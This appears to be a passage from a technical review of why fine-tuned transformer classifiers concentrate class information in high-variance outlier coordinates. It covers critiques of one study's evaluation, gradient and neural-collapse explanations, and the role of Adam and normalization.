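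The grid may thus explain part of the correlation on MRPC and QQP. It is a poor explanation for the correlation on QNLI, Rudman and colleagues' main example, because QNLI's classes are almost exactly balanced. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before the search would show whether the grid contributes to these correlations, and would take almost no extra computation.

### Scores in 128ths

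Some of the published scores seem to come from very small samples. All 15 scores for Pythia-410M (the full model, the principal outlier dimension and the best coordinate on each of five tasks) are within 0.01 of a percentage point of a whole number divided by 128. For example, 94.53% is 121/128 and 47.66% is 61/128. Only about one in 40 percentages with two decimals has this property, so it can't be chance that all 15 do. RoBERTa's three scores on RTE also have it.

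These numbers could not have come from the complete evaluation sets. MRPC has 408 evaluation examples, so four runs make 1,632 predictions, and the possible averages closest to Pythia-410M's 79.68% are 79.66% and 79.72%. Published counts for some of these sets differ slightly. For RTE, *CERT* (2020), a paper on pre-training, lists 278 pairs where others list 277, but neither count can give RoBERTa's 76.56%.

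The most likely explanation is that each Pythia-410M score rests on 128 predictions in total, perhaps from four runs that each evaluated 32 examples. The training batch size for this model was 32, so the evaluation may have covered only one batch per run. RoBERTa's batch size was 64, so the same mistake would give scores that are multiples of 1/256, and its RTE scores fit that pattern. This is an inference from the printed numbers. Rudman and colleagues say they evaluated on the validation data and do not mention subsampling.

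If the inference is right, the results for Pythia-410M are much less certain than the rest. The 0% loss on QNLI would mean that the full model and the single coordinate each got 117 of 128 predictions right. Even if all 128 examples are different, the standard error of that score is about 2.5 points, compared with less than half a point for one run on the full QNLI set. The model's score of 47.66% on RTE, which is below chance, would have a standard error of more than 4 points.

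### When one coordinate beats the full model

In seven cases the best single coordinate scores higher than the full model. The three largest improvements, of between 2.6% and 4.5%, are for RoBERTa on RTE and Pythia-410M on QNLI and QQP. The scores in these three cases are all multiples of 1/128, and the improvements amount to four, three and five more correct answers out of 128, respectively. The other four cases are BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and Pythia-70M on RTE, where the single coordinate classifies between one and three more sentence pairs correctly out of 277. None of the seven cases is good evidence that the other coordinates reduce accuracy.

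Selection alone could produce such gains. If someone tests 768 coordinates on the evaluation data and reports the highest score, that score will be partly due to luck. If all 768 were useless and independent, the best would still score about 60% on the 277 RTE pairs and about 64% on 128 examples. Real coordinates are correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

Rudman and colleagues report the "maximum" over all coordinates without stating whether they chose the best coordinate on training or evaluation data. The principal outlier dimension is one of the candidates, so if they had taken the highest evaluation score in each run, the average for the best coordinate could not be lower than the average for the principal one. In six cases it is lower. GPT-2's best coordinate, for example, scores 91.43% on SST-2, while its principal outlier dimension scores 91.69%. The other cases are GPT-2 on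 QNLI, DistilBERT on MRPC, Pythia-70M on MRPC and QQP, and Pythia-160M on QQP. They may have chosen the coordinate on training data, which would be the sound method, or chosen one coordinate for all four seeds, or used different samples in the two experiments. We can't tell which from the published numbers.

A single coordinate can also be more accurate than the full model because the two classifiers are fitted differently. The full vector contains at least as much information as the coordinate, since a linear head could put all its weight on that coordinate. But training fits the head to minimise cross-entropy, while the threshold search maximises accuracy directly and can correct a badly placed cut-off. A fairer comparison would run the same search on the full model's score difference, $z_1 - z_0$.

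### Missing comparisons

Rudman and colleagues did not apply their rule to the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether GPT-2's 91.69% comes mostly from fine-tuning or whether the coordinate already predicted sentiment fairly well. Earlier work shows that the second is possible. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict text without any sentiment labels. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit classified movie reviews from the IMDB dataset with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units.

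Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) come closest to the missing baseline for transformers in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. They froze all of RoBERTa's weights and trained only a soft prompt, a few artificial token vectors placed in front of the text. They then looked for single neurons that predict the label. Their neurons are intermediate values inside the feed-forward networks, not coordinates of the hidden state. A neuron predicts one class if its activation on a prompt token is above its training average, and the other class if it is below, so the scale of its activations doesn't affect the prediction.

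With trained prompts, the best neuron reached 91.6% accuracy on SST-2 and 86.0% on QNLI, compared with 91.8% and 85.7% for the whole model. With untrained prompts, it reached 78 to 83% on SST-2 and 65 to 70% on QNLI. A single neuron in a frozen model can therefore perform well above chance on these tasks before any training on them. If the same holds for hidden-state coordinates, part of the accuracy that Rudman and colleagues measured may predate fine-tuning.

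Wang and colleagues define a neuron's score as its accuracy on the development data at the best prompt position, so they choose and score the neuron on the same examples. Unlike Rudman and colleagues, they ran a control for this. The best neuron in a RoBERTa with random weights reached only 52.8% on SST-2 and 54.3% on QNLI, so luck in the selection can't account for scores near 90%.

Wang and colleagues also tried tasks with three classes, which Rudman and colleagues did not. A linear head with $K$ classes depends on $K-1$ score differences, so a single number is generally not enough for more than two classes. Wang and colleagues split each three-class task into two-class subtasks, took the best neuron for each, and trained a small classifier on those neurons. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, this classifier reached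 74.7%, against 76.8% for the whole model. On the sentiment of tweets, it reached 56.0%, against 70.0% for the whole model. The randomly weighted model scored 48.3% on the tweets in every trial, as it would if it always gave the most common answer. The selected neurons kept only about a third of the whole model's gain over that score. Two-class results therefore don't reliably predict results on tasks with more classes, even when the method can use more than one neuron.

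Rudman and colleagues did not check whether the one-coordinate classifier makes the same mistakes as the full model. On SST-2, GPT-2 and its top coordinate each misclassify about 72 of 872 sentences. The two agree on almost every sentence if they get the same ones wrong, but disagree on about 144 (16.5%) if their errors don't overlap. The paper's abstract claims that the value in one outlier dimension "drives downstream model decisions". Widespread disagreement would be evidence against that claim. Near-perfect agreement would show only that the coordinate and the decision are correlated, not that the model uses the coordinate to decide.

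## Why a classification loss produces a high-variance class direction

Rudman and colleagues found that coordinates with more variance usually classify better, but did not explain why. The pattern follows largely from the loss function. Training on two classes moves their embeddings apart along roughly one direction, so a coordinate aligned with that direction varies more and classifies better.

### The gradient for one example

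With a linear two-class head, the probability of class 1 depends on the embedding $h$ only through $(w_1-w_0)\cdot h$. Call this probability $p$, and let $y$ be 1 for an example of class 1 and 0 for an example of class 0. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss $L$ with respect to the embedding gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (p-y)\,(w_1-w_0).$$

A gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ would change the embedding by $\eta\,(y-p)(w_1-w_0)$. The vector $w_1-w_0$ is the same for every example. Only $y-p$ varies, and it is positive for class 1 and negative for class 0. Class 1 embeddings therefore move in the direction of $w_1-w_0$, and class 0 embeddings move in the opposite direction.

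Suppose a model gives $p = 0.6$ to both a positive and a negative review. The positive review's representation moves forward by $0.4\,\eta(w_1-w_0)$, and the negative one's moves back by $0.6\,\eta(w_1-w_0)$. Each step is scaled by the probability the model gives to the wrong class, so the steps shrink as the model becomes confident in the right one. This probability is 0.12 when the scores favour the right class by 2, 0.018 when they favour it by 4, and 0.0025 when they favour it by 6. It never reaches zero, so without a penalty on large values the gap between the classes would keep widening, but more and more slowly.

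With $K$ classes, the gradient is $\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,w_k$. The coefficients sum to zero, so the gradient is a combination of differences between weight vectors. These differences span a space of at most $K-1$ dimensions, which is a single direction for two classes.

Each training example also changes the head, shifting $w_1-w_0$ by $2\eta\,(y-p)\,h$. Early in training, $p$ is close to 0.5, so the average change over a balanced dataset is about $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(\bar h_1-\bar h_0)$, where $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_0$ are the average embeddings of the two classes. The head therefore turns towards the direction in which the classes already differ, while the embeddings move further apart along the head's direction. Together, these changes can widen a small gap left over from pre-training.

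Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat this kind of mutual reinforcement as a general principle of layered networks. In a network of two linear layers, the size of each layer's weights sets how fast the other layer changes. Growth starts slowly, then accelerates, and is fastest along the directions most correlated with the targets. They derive informally that such a network ends up with only as many feature directions as outputs, assuming small initial weights and a squared-error loss. A pre-trained transformer starts with large, structured weights, so the result is at best a guide to what fine-tuning does.

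### Shared weights

Training can't adjust embeddings one at a time. It adjusts the weights of the transformer, which all examples share. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, work out how an embedding moves as a result. For a linear two-class head, their formula for one small step on $N$ examples becomes

$$\Delta h_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} K_{jn}\,(w_1-w_0)\,(y_n-p_n).$$

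The matrix $K_{jn}$ describes how a weight change made for example $n$ affects the embedding of example $j$. If everything before the head is a single linear layer, $K_{jn}$ only multiplies the vector by the similarity of the two inputs, and every embedding stays exactly on its line. In a transformer, $K_{jn}$ can also rotate the vector, so embeddings can move off their lines. If the head has an extra non-linear layer, the direction of the gradient also varies from example to example. The one-line result is exact for the gradient at a linear head and approximate for the resulting movement of the embeddings.

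Ren and colleagues also observe, in image classifiers, that the length of the head's weight vector changes little during fine-tuning. This helps explain why variance grows. A score difference is the length of $w_1-w_0$ times the embedding's position along it, so if the head hardly grows, the embeddings have to spread out to produce larger score differences. For example, if $w_1-w_0$ has length 0.8, score differences of +4 and −4 require embeddings 5 units on either side of the threshold, and this gap of 10 adds 25 to the variance along the class direction. A head ten times as long would need a gap of only 1, which adds 0.25.

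In their experiments, the embeddings moved less when the head was first trained alone for longer. The head's predictions are then closer to the labels when fine-tuning starts, so $y-p$ is smaller. If the loss drives the growth of the largest variances in a text classifier, the same preparation should reduce that growth. Rudman and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) provides direct evidence that the gap grows. It tracks the centres of label clusters in BERT's last layer during fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging. The centres of three neighbouring labels started close together and moved apart in different directions, as expected from the gradient when there are more than two classes. The distance from a label to its nearest neighbour generally increased, although for some labels it temporarily fell.

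### Variance and accuracy from the same gap

If two equally common classes each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ along a coordinate, and their means are $d$ apart, the total variance along that coordinate is $s^2+d^2/4$, where $d^2/4$ is the between-class part. The best threshold for separating the classes is halfway between the means, and its accuracy is $\Phi(d/(2s))$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

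| Gap between class averages | Threshold accuracy | Total variance | Between-class share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $s^2$ | 0% |
| $s$ | 69% | $1.25\,s^2$ | 20% |
| $2s$ | 84% | $2\,s^2$ | 50% |
| $4s$ | 97.7% | $5\,s^2$ | 80% |
| $6s$ | 99.9% | $10\,s^2$ | 90% |

If nearly all other coordinates have a variance close to $s^2$, a coordinate passes the five-times rule when its gap reaches about $4s$, which gives it an accuracy of about 98%. In general, a coordinate with variance $r$ times $s^2$ has accuracy $\Phi(\sqrt{r-1})$. Among coordinates with the same within-class spread, a larger gap raises both variance and accuracy, so ranking by either gives the same order. This is enough to explain the strong correlation that Rudman and colleagues report.

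In real models, though, within-class spread varies across coordinates. On QNLI, BERT's principal outlier dimension classifies far less accurately than its fifth-ranked outlier. Under the bell-curve assumption, their accuracies imply that about 21% of the variance on the principal dimension is between classes, compared with about 61% on the fifth-ranked one. Most of the principal dimension's variance would then come from differences unrelated to the label.

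The argument also holds only if most coordinates have little or no gap. If all 768 coordinates had a gap of $4s$, each would classify with 97.7% accuracy, but none would be an outlier because the average variance would rise fivefold too. The variance also depends on class balance. On MRPC, where 68.4% of the pairs belong to one class, a gap of $4s$ gives a variance of only about $4.5\,s^2$, which is below the threshold.

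The bell curves are the weakest assumption. They imply that a coordinate with GPT-2's accuracy on SST-2, 91.69%, has a variance of only $2.9\,s^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation within each class. Such a coordinate would be an outlier only if its within-class spread were larger than a typical coordinate's. Fine-tuning may instead produce two tight clusters, with some inputs in the wrong one. If the clusters are a distance $D$ apart and a share $e$ of each class lands in the wrong cluster, the variance is $D^2/4$ whatever the error rate, and the share of that variance that lies between the classes is $(1-2e)^2$. This share is 71% with 8% errors and 4% with 40% errors.

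A coordinate can therefore have enormous variance and still classify poorly, because it separates the inputs by the model's predictions, which are often wrong. This could be how GPT-2's principal outlier dimension keeps most of the full model's small gain over guessing on RTE. Histograms of the coordinate for each true class would distinguish the two patterns, but Rudman and colleagues published only accuracies and variances.

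### Neural collapse

In the extreme case, the within-class variance disappears. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed networks approaching this state in image classification. They trained three types of network on seven datasets with equally many examples per class for 300 or 350 passes, long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training data. The embeddings of each class converged towards their average. Once the overall mean was subtracted, the class averages approached equal lengths, with equal angles between them that were as large as possible. The head's weight vectors lined up with these averages, and the predicted class became the one whose average was nearest to the example's embedding.

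For $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred class averages approaches $-1/(K-1)$, and the averages span $K-1$ directions. With two classes the cosine is −1, so the averages are opposite points on one line. Complete collapse therefore leaves all the variance of a two-class model's representations in a single direction.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) proves that this arrangement minimises a simplified version of the training problem. The simplified problem treats each embedding as a free variable that training can set directly, as in the single-example gradient above. Its loss is cross-entropy plus penalties on the squared sizes of the head's weights and of the embeddings. With balanced classes and at least as many coordinates as classes, every global minimum is fully collapsed. With more coordinates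 than classes, the loss also has no other local minima where training could get stuck.

Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that the choice of optimizer hardly matters, and three optimizers all led to collapse in their image experiments. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. A theorem about where the minima lie doesn't guarantee that a particular training run gets close to one.

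*Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves, without assuming free embeddings, that the best solutions of the full training problem for transformers are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth. The proof assumes balanced classes, a penalty on large weights, and labels that the input text fully determines. The last condition suits sentiment classification but not next-word prediction, where the same text can continue in many ways. For transformers with two linear layers in each feed-forward network, such as BERT and GPT-2, the proof also requires the penalty to weaken as depth increases, except in the head.

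Their experiments with small transformers on IMDB movie reviews agreed with the theory, and collapse was more complete in deeper models. But they trained for 5,000 passes over the data, whereas Rudman and colleagues trained for two to five.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers normally expect collapse: few classes relative to the number of coordinates, equally common classes, consistent labels, and training that continues past zero error towards zero loss. Two-class fine-tuning easily meets the first condition, but the classes in MRPC and QQP are not equally common, and a few passes over the data may well be too few to approach zero loss. Full collapse is therefore unlikely in ordinary fine-tuned text models, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds no strong evidence of it in BERT.

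A dominant class direction requires much less than full collapse. In the table above, a fifth of the variance is still within classes when a coordinate reaches the five-times threshold. In *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) study a case closer to fine-tuning, in which the embeddings must stay near given starting values. They prove that optimisation still reduces within-class variability from its starting level, but does not necessarily eliminate it.

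### Isotropy and tight clusters

Some researchers have argued that embeddings should be isotropic, with variance spread evenly over all directions. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that this goal conflicts with classification. They first rotate the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated. The variance on each axis is then half the average squared difference between pairs of points. The rest of their argument compares three objectives:

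- Good clusters need small distances between points with the same label and large distances between points with different labels.
- In their formulation, isotropy requires large distances between all pairs of points, including pairs with the same label.
- A linear classifier scores a class by the dot product of the embedding and the class's weight vector. Apart from changes in length, raising this score means moving the embedding closer to that vector, so at the optimum all points with the same label coincide.

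The first and third objectives pull same-label points together, and the second spreads them out. Mickus and colleagues conclude that a set of points cannot both be isotropic and have well-defined clusters.

This claim is too strong in general. For example, three tight clusters of equal size at the corners of an equilateral triangle have the same variance in every direction of the plane. Mickus and colleagues introduce the error when they drop the denominator of a cosine from their isotropy objective, a step they acknowledge among the paper's limitations. The remaining sum of squared distances between all pairs measures the total variance, not how evenly it is spread across directions.

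The conclusion holds when there are few classes, and neural collapse explains it more simply. $K$ tight clusters have variance in at most $K-1$ directions, so two clusters vary along only one direction, and filling a 768-dimensional space evenly would take 769 clusters.

Their experiments support this narrower claim. They took sentence embeddings from existing models and optimised them directly, together with a linear classifier, without changing the models themselves. On eight GLUE tasks, with embeddings from three models, the clusters became tighter and isotropy fell in all 24 combinations. The correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.84 to −0.94, but any two quantities that change steadily in opposite directions during training will correlate strongly, so the informative result is the direction of the change. Because each embedding could move freely, these experiments test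 the effect of the loss without the constraints that a transformer's shared weights would impose. Mickus and colleagues also note that their argument does not cover held-out data or non-linear classifiers.

### How many directions the labels supply

If the loss creates new directions, their number should depend on how many independent things the model has to predict. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tests this in a world model, a network that learns an internal state for predicting how an environment changes. In the main experiments, four hidden quantities control part of an image, and a high-variance distractor dominates the rest. When the model is trained to reconstruct the image, its state contains little information about the four quantities. Vakalis adds an output that must predict one, two, three or four independent linear combinations of them,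 and counts how many quantities a linear rule can recover from the state.

The counts were one, two, three and four. Giving a single target more weight in the loss still produced only one direction, and shuffled targets produced none. The pattern therefore depends on the number of independent targets and their correct pairing with the inputs, not on the strength of the training signal. It also appeared when the targets went through the part of the model that predicts future rewards, although one run gave a different result under some thresholds.

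A two-class label supplies one independent target, since the probability of one class fixes the other. By analogy, fine-tuning for sentiment should add one direction, and a three-class task should add two, provided the model has not already learned those directions in another way. When all four quantities were directly visible in each image, reconstruction alone made them recoverable, and the extra targets added nothing. This condition greatly limits the analogy, because a language model learns a great deal from pre-training and may already have a sentiment direction. In that case, fine-tuning could only enlarge the existing direction.

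Vakalis also measures whether a direction is recoverable, not how much variance it has. The distractor remained recoverable after the new directions appeared. The experiments therefore support the prediction of one direction per independent target, but they provide no evidence that this direction will dominate the variance. They also use small models and artificial environments, and their targets are linear combinations instead of class labels.

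### Variance shares in fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa

In *Shrink the longest*, Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky (2025) measured how much variance the leading directions hold in fine-tuned text classifiers. They trained BERT and RoBERTa for ten epochs on MRPC and on CoLA, the grammatical acceptability task that Rudman and colleagues left out. They then computed the principal components of the classification token's final-layer vectors after subtracting the mean. The first component is the direction with the most variance, and each later component is the direction with the most variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The table gives each component's share of the variance without the regularizer they propose, which reduces the first component's share. Each figure is an average over five runs and the last 30% of training.

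| Model and task | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 83.2% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| BERT, MRPC | 73.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 70.0% | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| BERT, CoLA | 66.0% | 3.8% | 1.8% |

One large component followed by a steep drop fits the gradient argument's prediction for two classes. Anisotropy also rose during fine-tuning, which Kudrjashov and colleagues attribute partly to a new direction perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. For a linear head, that is the direction of $w_1-w_0$. They do not report the angle between this direction and the first component, or how well the first component classifies, so matching the two remains an interpretation. The new direction can account for only part of the anisotropy, because pre-trained models have dominant directions before they are trained on any labels.

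Each of these components can involve many coordinates. If RoBERTa's first component on MRPC lay entirely along one coordinate, that coordinate would have about 640 times the average variance. If the component were spread evenly over 100 coordinates, all 100 would be outlier dimensions, but if it were spread evenly over all 768, there would be no outliers. The classifier could be equally accurate in each case. In the simplified problem of Zhu and colleagues, rotating all the embeddings and the head together leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss alone does not favor placing the class signal on any particular coordinate.

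## Why the class signal falls on particular coordinates

The loss does not depend on which coordinates carry the class signal, so the signal could be strong along a direction and still be almost undetectable on each individual coordinate.

### From a direction to a coordinate

Suppose two equally common classes have averages $4s$ apart along the class direction, and every coordinate has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ within each class. The best threshold along that direction is right 97.7% of the time. If the direction is a unit vector with weight $u_i$ on coordinate $i$, the class averages on that coordinate differ by $4s|u_i|$, and the best threshold on it has accuracy $\Phi(2|u_i|)$. With equal weights on all 768 coordinates, each weight is $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, so the averages on each coordinate differ by $0.14s$ and the best threshold is 53%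 accurate.

| Coordinates sharing the direction equally | Weight on each | Accuracy of one coordinate | Gap along the direction needed for 97.7% on one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97.7% | $4s$ |
| 4 | 0.5 | 84% | $8s$ |
| 16 | 0.25 | 69% | $16s$ |
| 64 | 0.125 | 60% | $32s$ |
| 768 | 0.036 | 53% | $111s$ |

A random direction has less even weights than the direction in the last row. Its largest weight is typically about 0.12, so its best coordinate would reach about 59%. A single coordinate can therefore do well only if the direction gives it a large weight, or if the classes are extremely far apart relative to the noise.

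GPT-2's top coordinate and its full vector have nearly the same accuracy on SST-2, which under these assumptions would mean that the coordinate holds over 99% of the direction's squared weight. But the assumptions may be wrong. If fine-tuning produces two tight, distant clusters with some inputs in the wrong one, a classifier using only a low-weight coordinate could misclassify nearly the same inputs as the full model.

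Separations that large are plausible. Kudrjashov and colleagues found that one direction held 73% of the variance in BERT fine-tuned on MRPC. Suppose this direction separates the classes into two tight clusters and is random relative to the coordinates, and that the other directions share the remaining variance equally. A coordinate with a typical weight in the class direction would then put about 95% of inputs on the same side as the direction does. About eight of the 768 coordinates would also pass the five-times rule, because a random direction has larger weights on some coordinates than on others, and these eight would split the inputs almost exactly as the direction does. Outlier dimensions that predict the label can therefore appear even if no coordinate has a special role.

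### One old outlier or many copies

Published results suggest that in GPT-2, an outlier left over from pre-training carries the class signal. The outliers in all 20 runs came from the same few coordinates, and the best single coordinate always had one of the highest variances. A new random direction in each run would not produce this pattern.

In BERT, many coordinates may each carry a copy of the same label signal. Nearly all of its 62 pooled outliers are new, and some classify much better than the principal outlier. The random-direction calculation fits this pattern fairly well, but twenty unrelated directions that each account for 73% of the variance would produce about 150 distinct outliers rather than 62. BERT's real directions therefore probably overlap between runs or account for less of the variance.

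Correlations between coordinates would help tell the patterns apart. Two coordinates with gaps of $4s$ and independent noise have a correlation of 0.8 over all inputs, because both follow the label, but zero within each class. Two exact copies have a correlation of 1 (or −1, if one has the opposite sign) both over all inputs and within each class. Combining coordinates also improves accuracy if their noise is independent, but not if they are copies.

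Another test is to multiply all the embeddings by the same random rotation matrix and then search the new coordinates. The rotation doesn't reduce the accuracy a linear head can reach, but if the class direction lies on one coordinate and has a gap of only $4s$, the best one-coordinate accuracy would fall from 97.7% to about 59%.

However, the best accuracy alone could be misleading, because if the class direction holds most of the variance, many rotated coordinates will classify well even if only one did before. The whole distribution of accuracies and variances is more informative. In the pattern suggested for GPT-2, rotation should increase the number of coordinates that classify well and sharply reduce the highest variance. Both should change much less in the pattern suggested for BERT. Rudman and colleagues report neither correlations nor a rotation test.

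### Rotation tests on pre-trained models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a rotation test on 12 pre-trained models, including GPT-2 and Pythia. For each linguistic feature, they found the coordinate most correlated with it on one set of examples and measured the correlation on another. They then repeated this after random rotations, and after a rotation trained to make the match as good as possible.

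The original coordinates did slightly better than random ones. Their average advantage in correlation ranged from 0.018 for grammatical acceptability to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people perceive a word's meaning through each sense. The advantage was 0.032 for emotional ratings such as pleasantness, the closest feature to review sentiment, and it appeared in nine of the 12 models. The trained rotation did much better than the original coordinates on every target. Pre-training therefore gives coordinates some meaning, but far too little to explain why a single coordinate performs nearly as well as a whole classifier.

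The researchers also excluded the first token, and the last one when it was punctuation or a special token, because the huge activations at those positions had inflated their results. Their test is therefore better evidence about ordinary coordinates than about extreme ones.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) goes further and concludes that, to a first approximation, separately trained models of the same design have randomly rotated coordinates. A tool for extracting features from one model's hidden states failed on another model's, but worked well after a single fitted rotation. This doesn't rule out a small preference for particular coordinates. Two models that used the same coordinates in a different order would also need a large rotation to align them, whereas the matching method of de Varda and colleagues ignores order.

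In the Pythia models, the advantage of the original coordinates grew from 0.003 at the start of pre-training, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.014 at the end. Something in training must therefore produce the advantage, and the optimizer is the most likely cause.

### Coordinate-wise scaling by Adam

An optimizer turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam, the standard choice for transformers, rescales the step for each weight separately:

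$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\hat m_i$ is a running average of the gradient for weight $i$, $\hat v_i$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose two weights have a constant gradient of (3, 4). Leaving out the minus sign and the learning rate, SGD steps along (3, 4), while Adam steps along (1, 1), because it divides each entry by its own size. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), which is the direction (3, 4) in the old axes. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike SGD's. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well under most rotations of their weights, and that training gets worse as more weights are rotated together.

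In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) used a process of elimination to attribute extreme values in a few coordinates to the Adam optimizer. They measured kurtosis, the heaviness of a distribution's tails, across the coordinates of one token's vector. Kurtosis should be about 3 if features point in random directions, and higher if a few coordinates have extreme values. It was much higher in their 200-million-parameter model, and replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not lower it. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the axes used inside the layers. The heavy tails then appeared on the layers' axes and disappeared from the residual stream, with no loss in performance. This counts against limited numerical precision as the cause. The attribution to Adam was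 provisional because they had not trained a model without it.

*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) compares Adam with SGD plus momentum on a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

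*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam's rescaling step and rotates the result back. The table shows results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, all using a modified attention formula that lets a token attend to nothing. Lower perplexity means better next-word prediction.

| Optimizer | Normalization gains | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
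|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one shared gain | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum (8 times longer training) | one shared gain | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared gain | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| Adam | one per coordinate (LayerNorm) | 244.7 | 26.5 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate (LayerNorm) | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that Adam's choice of axes matters. The last two show that it is not the only cause, since outliers returned under OrthoAdam when each coordinate had its own gain, and also under ordinary attention, with a kurtosis of 323. The published GPT-2 has both features, so Adam alone may not account for its outliers.

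The type of rotation may matter too. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam along axes learned from the gradients. In a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary LayerNorm, switching from AdamW (a common variant of Adam) to SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved perplexity. They define kurtosis differently, with a minimum of 1, so these values aren't comparable with those in the table. Removing the normalization layers also greatly reduced outliers under AdamW, so He, Noci and colleagues attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization and AdamW.

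At a larger scale, Park, Lee and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025). Its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. They used Muon, an optimizer that rescales whole directions of a weight matrix's gradient instead of single weights. But they also used a single normalization gain and an extra layer after the word embeddings, so the result can't be attributed to Muon alone.

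These experiments are far from explaining where the class signal goes. Kurtosis over one vector's coordinates measures the size of the values, so a coordinate that is large but the same for every input raises it without distinguishing any inputs. The experiments also don't show how Adam concentrates anything. In the two-weight example, Adam made the step more even, and Caples and Neuhaus leave the exact mechanism open.

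The experiments also concern pre-training, which uses much larger steps than fine-tuning. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers in the experiments by He and colleagues, and Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models at 0.00001. Adam may therefore have only a small effect during fine-tuning. The limited direct evidence is consistent with this. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Adam and Muon in LoRA fine-tuning and finds only slightly lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four benchmarks.

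A direct test would be to fine-tune the same GPT-2 with Adam and with a rotated version of Adam, then compare the one-coordinate accuracies. Switching to Muon would be a less clean test, because *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) traces problems with fine-tuning Adam-pretrained models using Muon to a mismatch between the two optimizers. Caples and Neuhaus guess that outliers created by Adam would survive later training with SGD, which neither favors nor disfavors particular coordinates. If they are right, pre-training with Adam could have made GPT-2's coordinate ready to carry the class signal, even if the choice of fine-tuning optimizer made little difference.

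### Normalization gains and weight updates

A LayerNorm gain multiplies one coordinate, so it can make that coordinate an outlier without changing how well the coordinate classifies. The gain can also affect where the class signal grows. A gain of 3 triples the gradient that reaches the earlier layers through that coordinate, then triples the resulting change in the coordinate's output. Other things being equal, plain gradient descent would therefore move the output nine times as far as it would with a gain of 1. Adam cancels the increase in the gradient, so the output would move about three times as far.

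Large gains form early in pre-training. When Kovaleva and colleagues pre-trained a medium-sized BERT, some gains and offsets began to diverge from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall. But trainable gains are not necessary for outliers, since He and colleagues found outliers in models without them.

In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, saved the weights after every pass over the data, and extracted the main directions in which each layer's weights had moved. They then started again from the pre-trained models and trained the encoder layers only along those directions, usually with 32 adjustable numbers per layer. BERT's average score on eight GLUE tasks was 81.2, compared with 82.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and 72.5 for the same number of random directions. A few weights had abnormally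 large updates when the model was trained along the task-derived directions, but not when it was trained along random ones.

The "outlier dimensions" that Zhang and colleagues describe are individual weights, not coordinates of the hidden state. A layer has about 7.1 million weights, whereas a hidden state in these models has 768 coordinates. Zeroing the single most extreme weight in each layer had almost no effect. Zeroing about 0.3% of the encoder's weights reduced BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 91.95% to 50.92%, while zeroing the same number of random weights left it at 91.79%.

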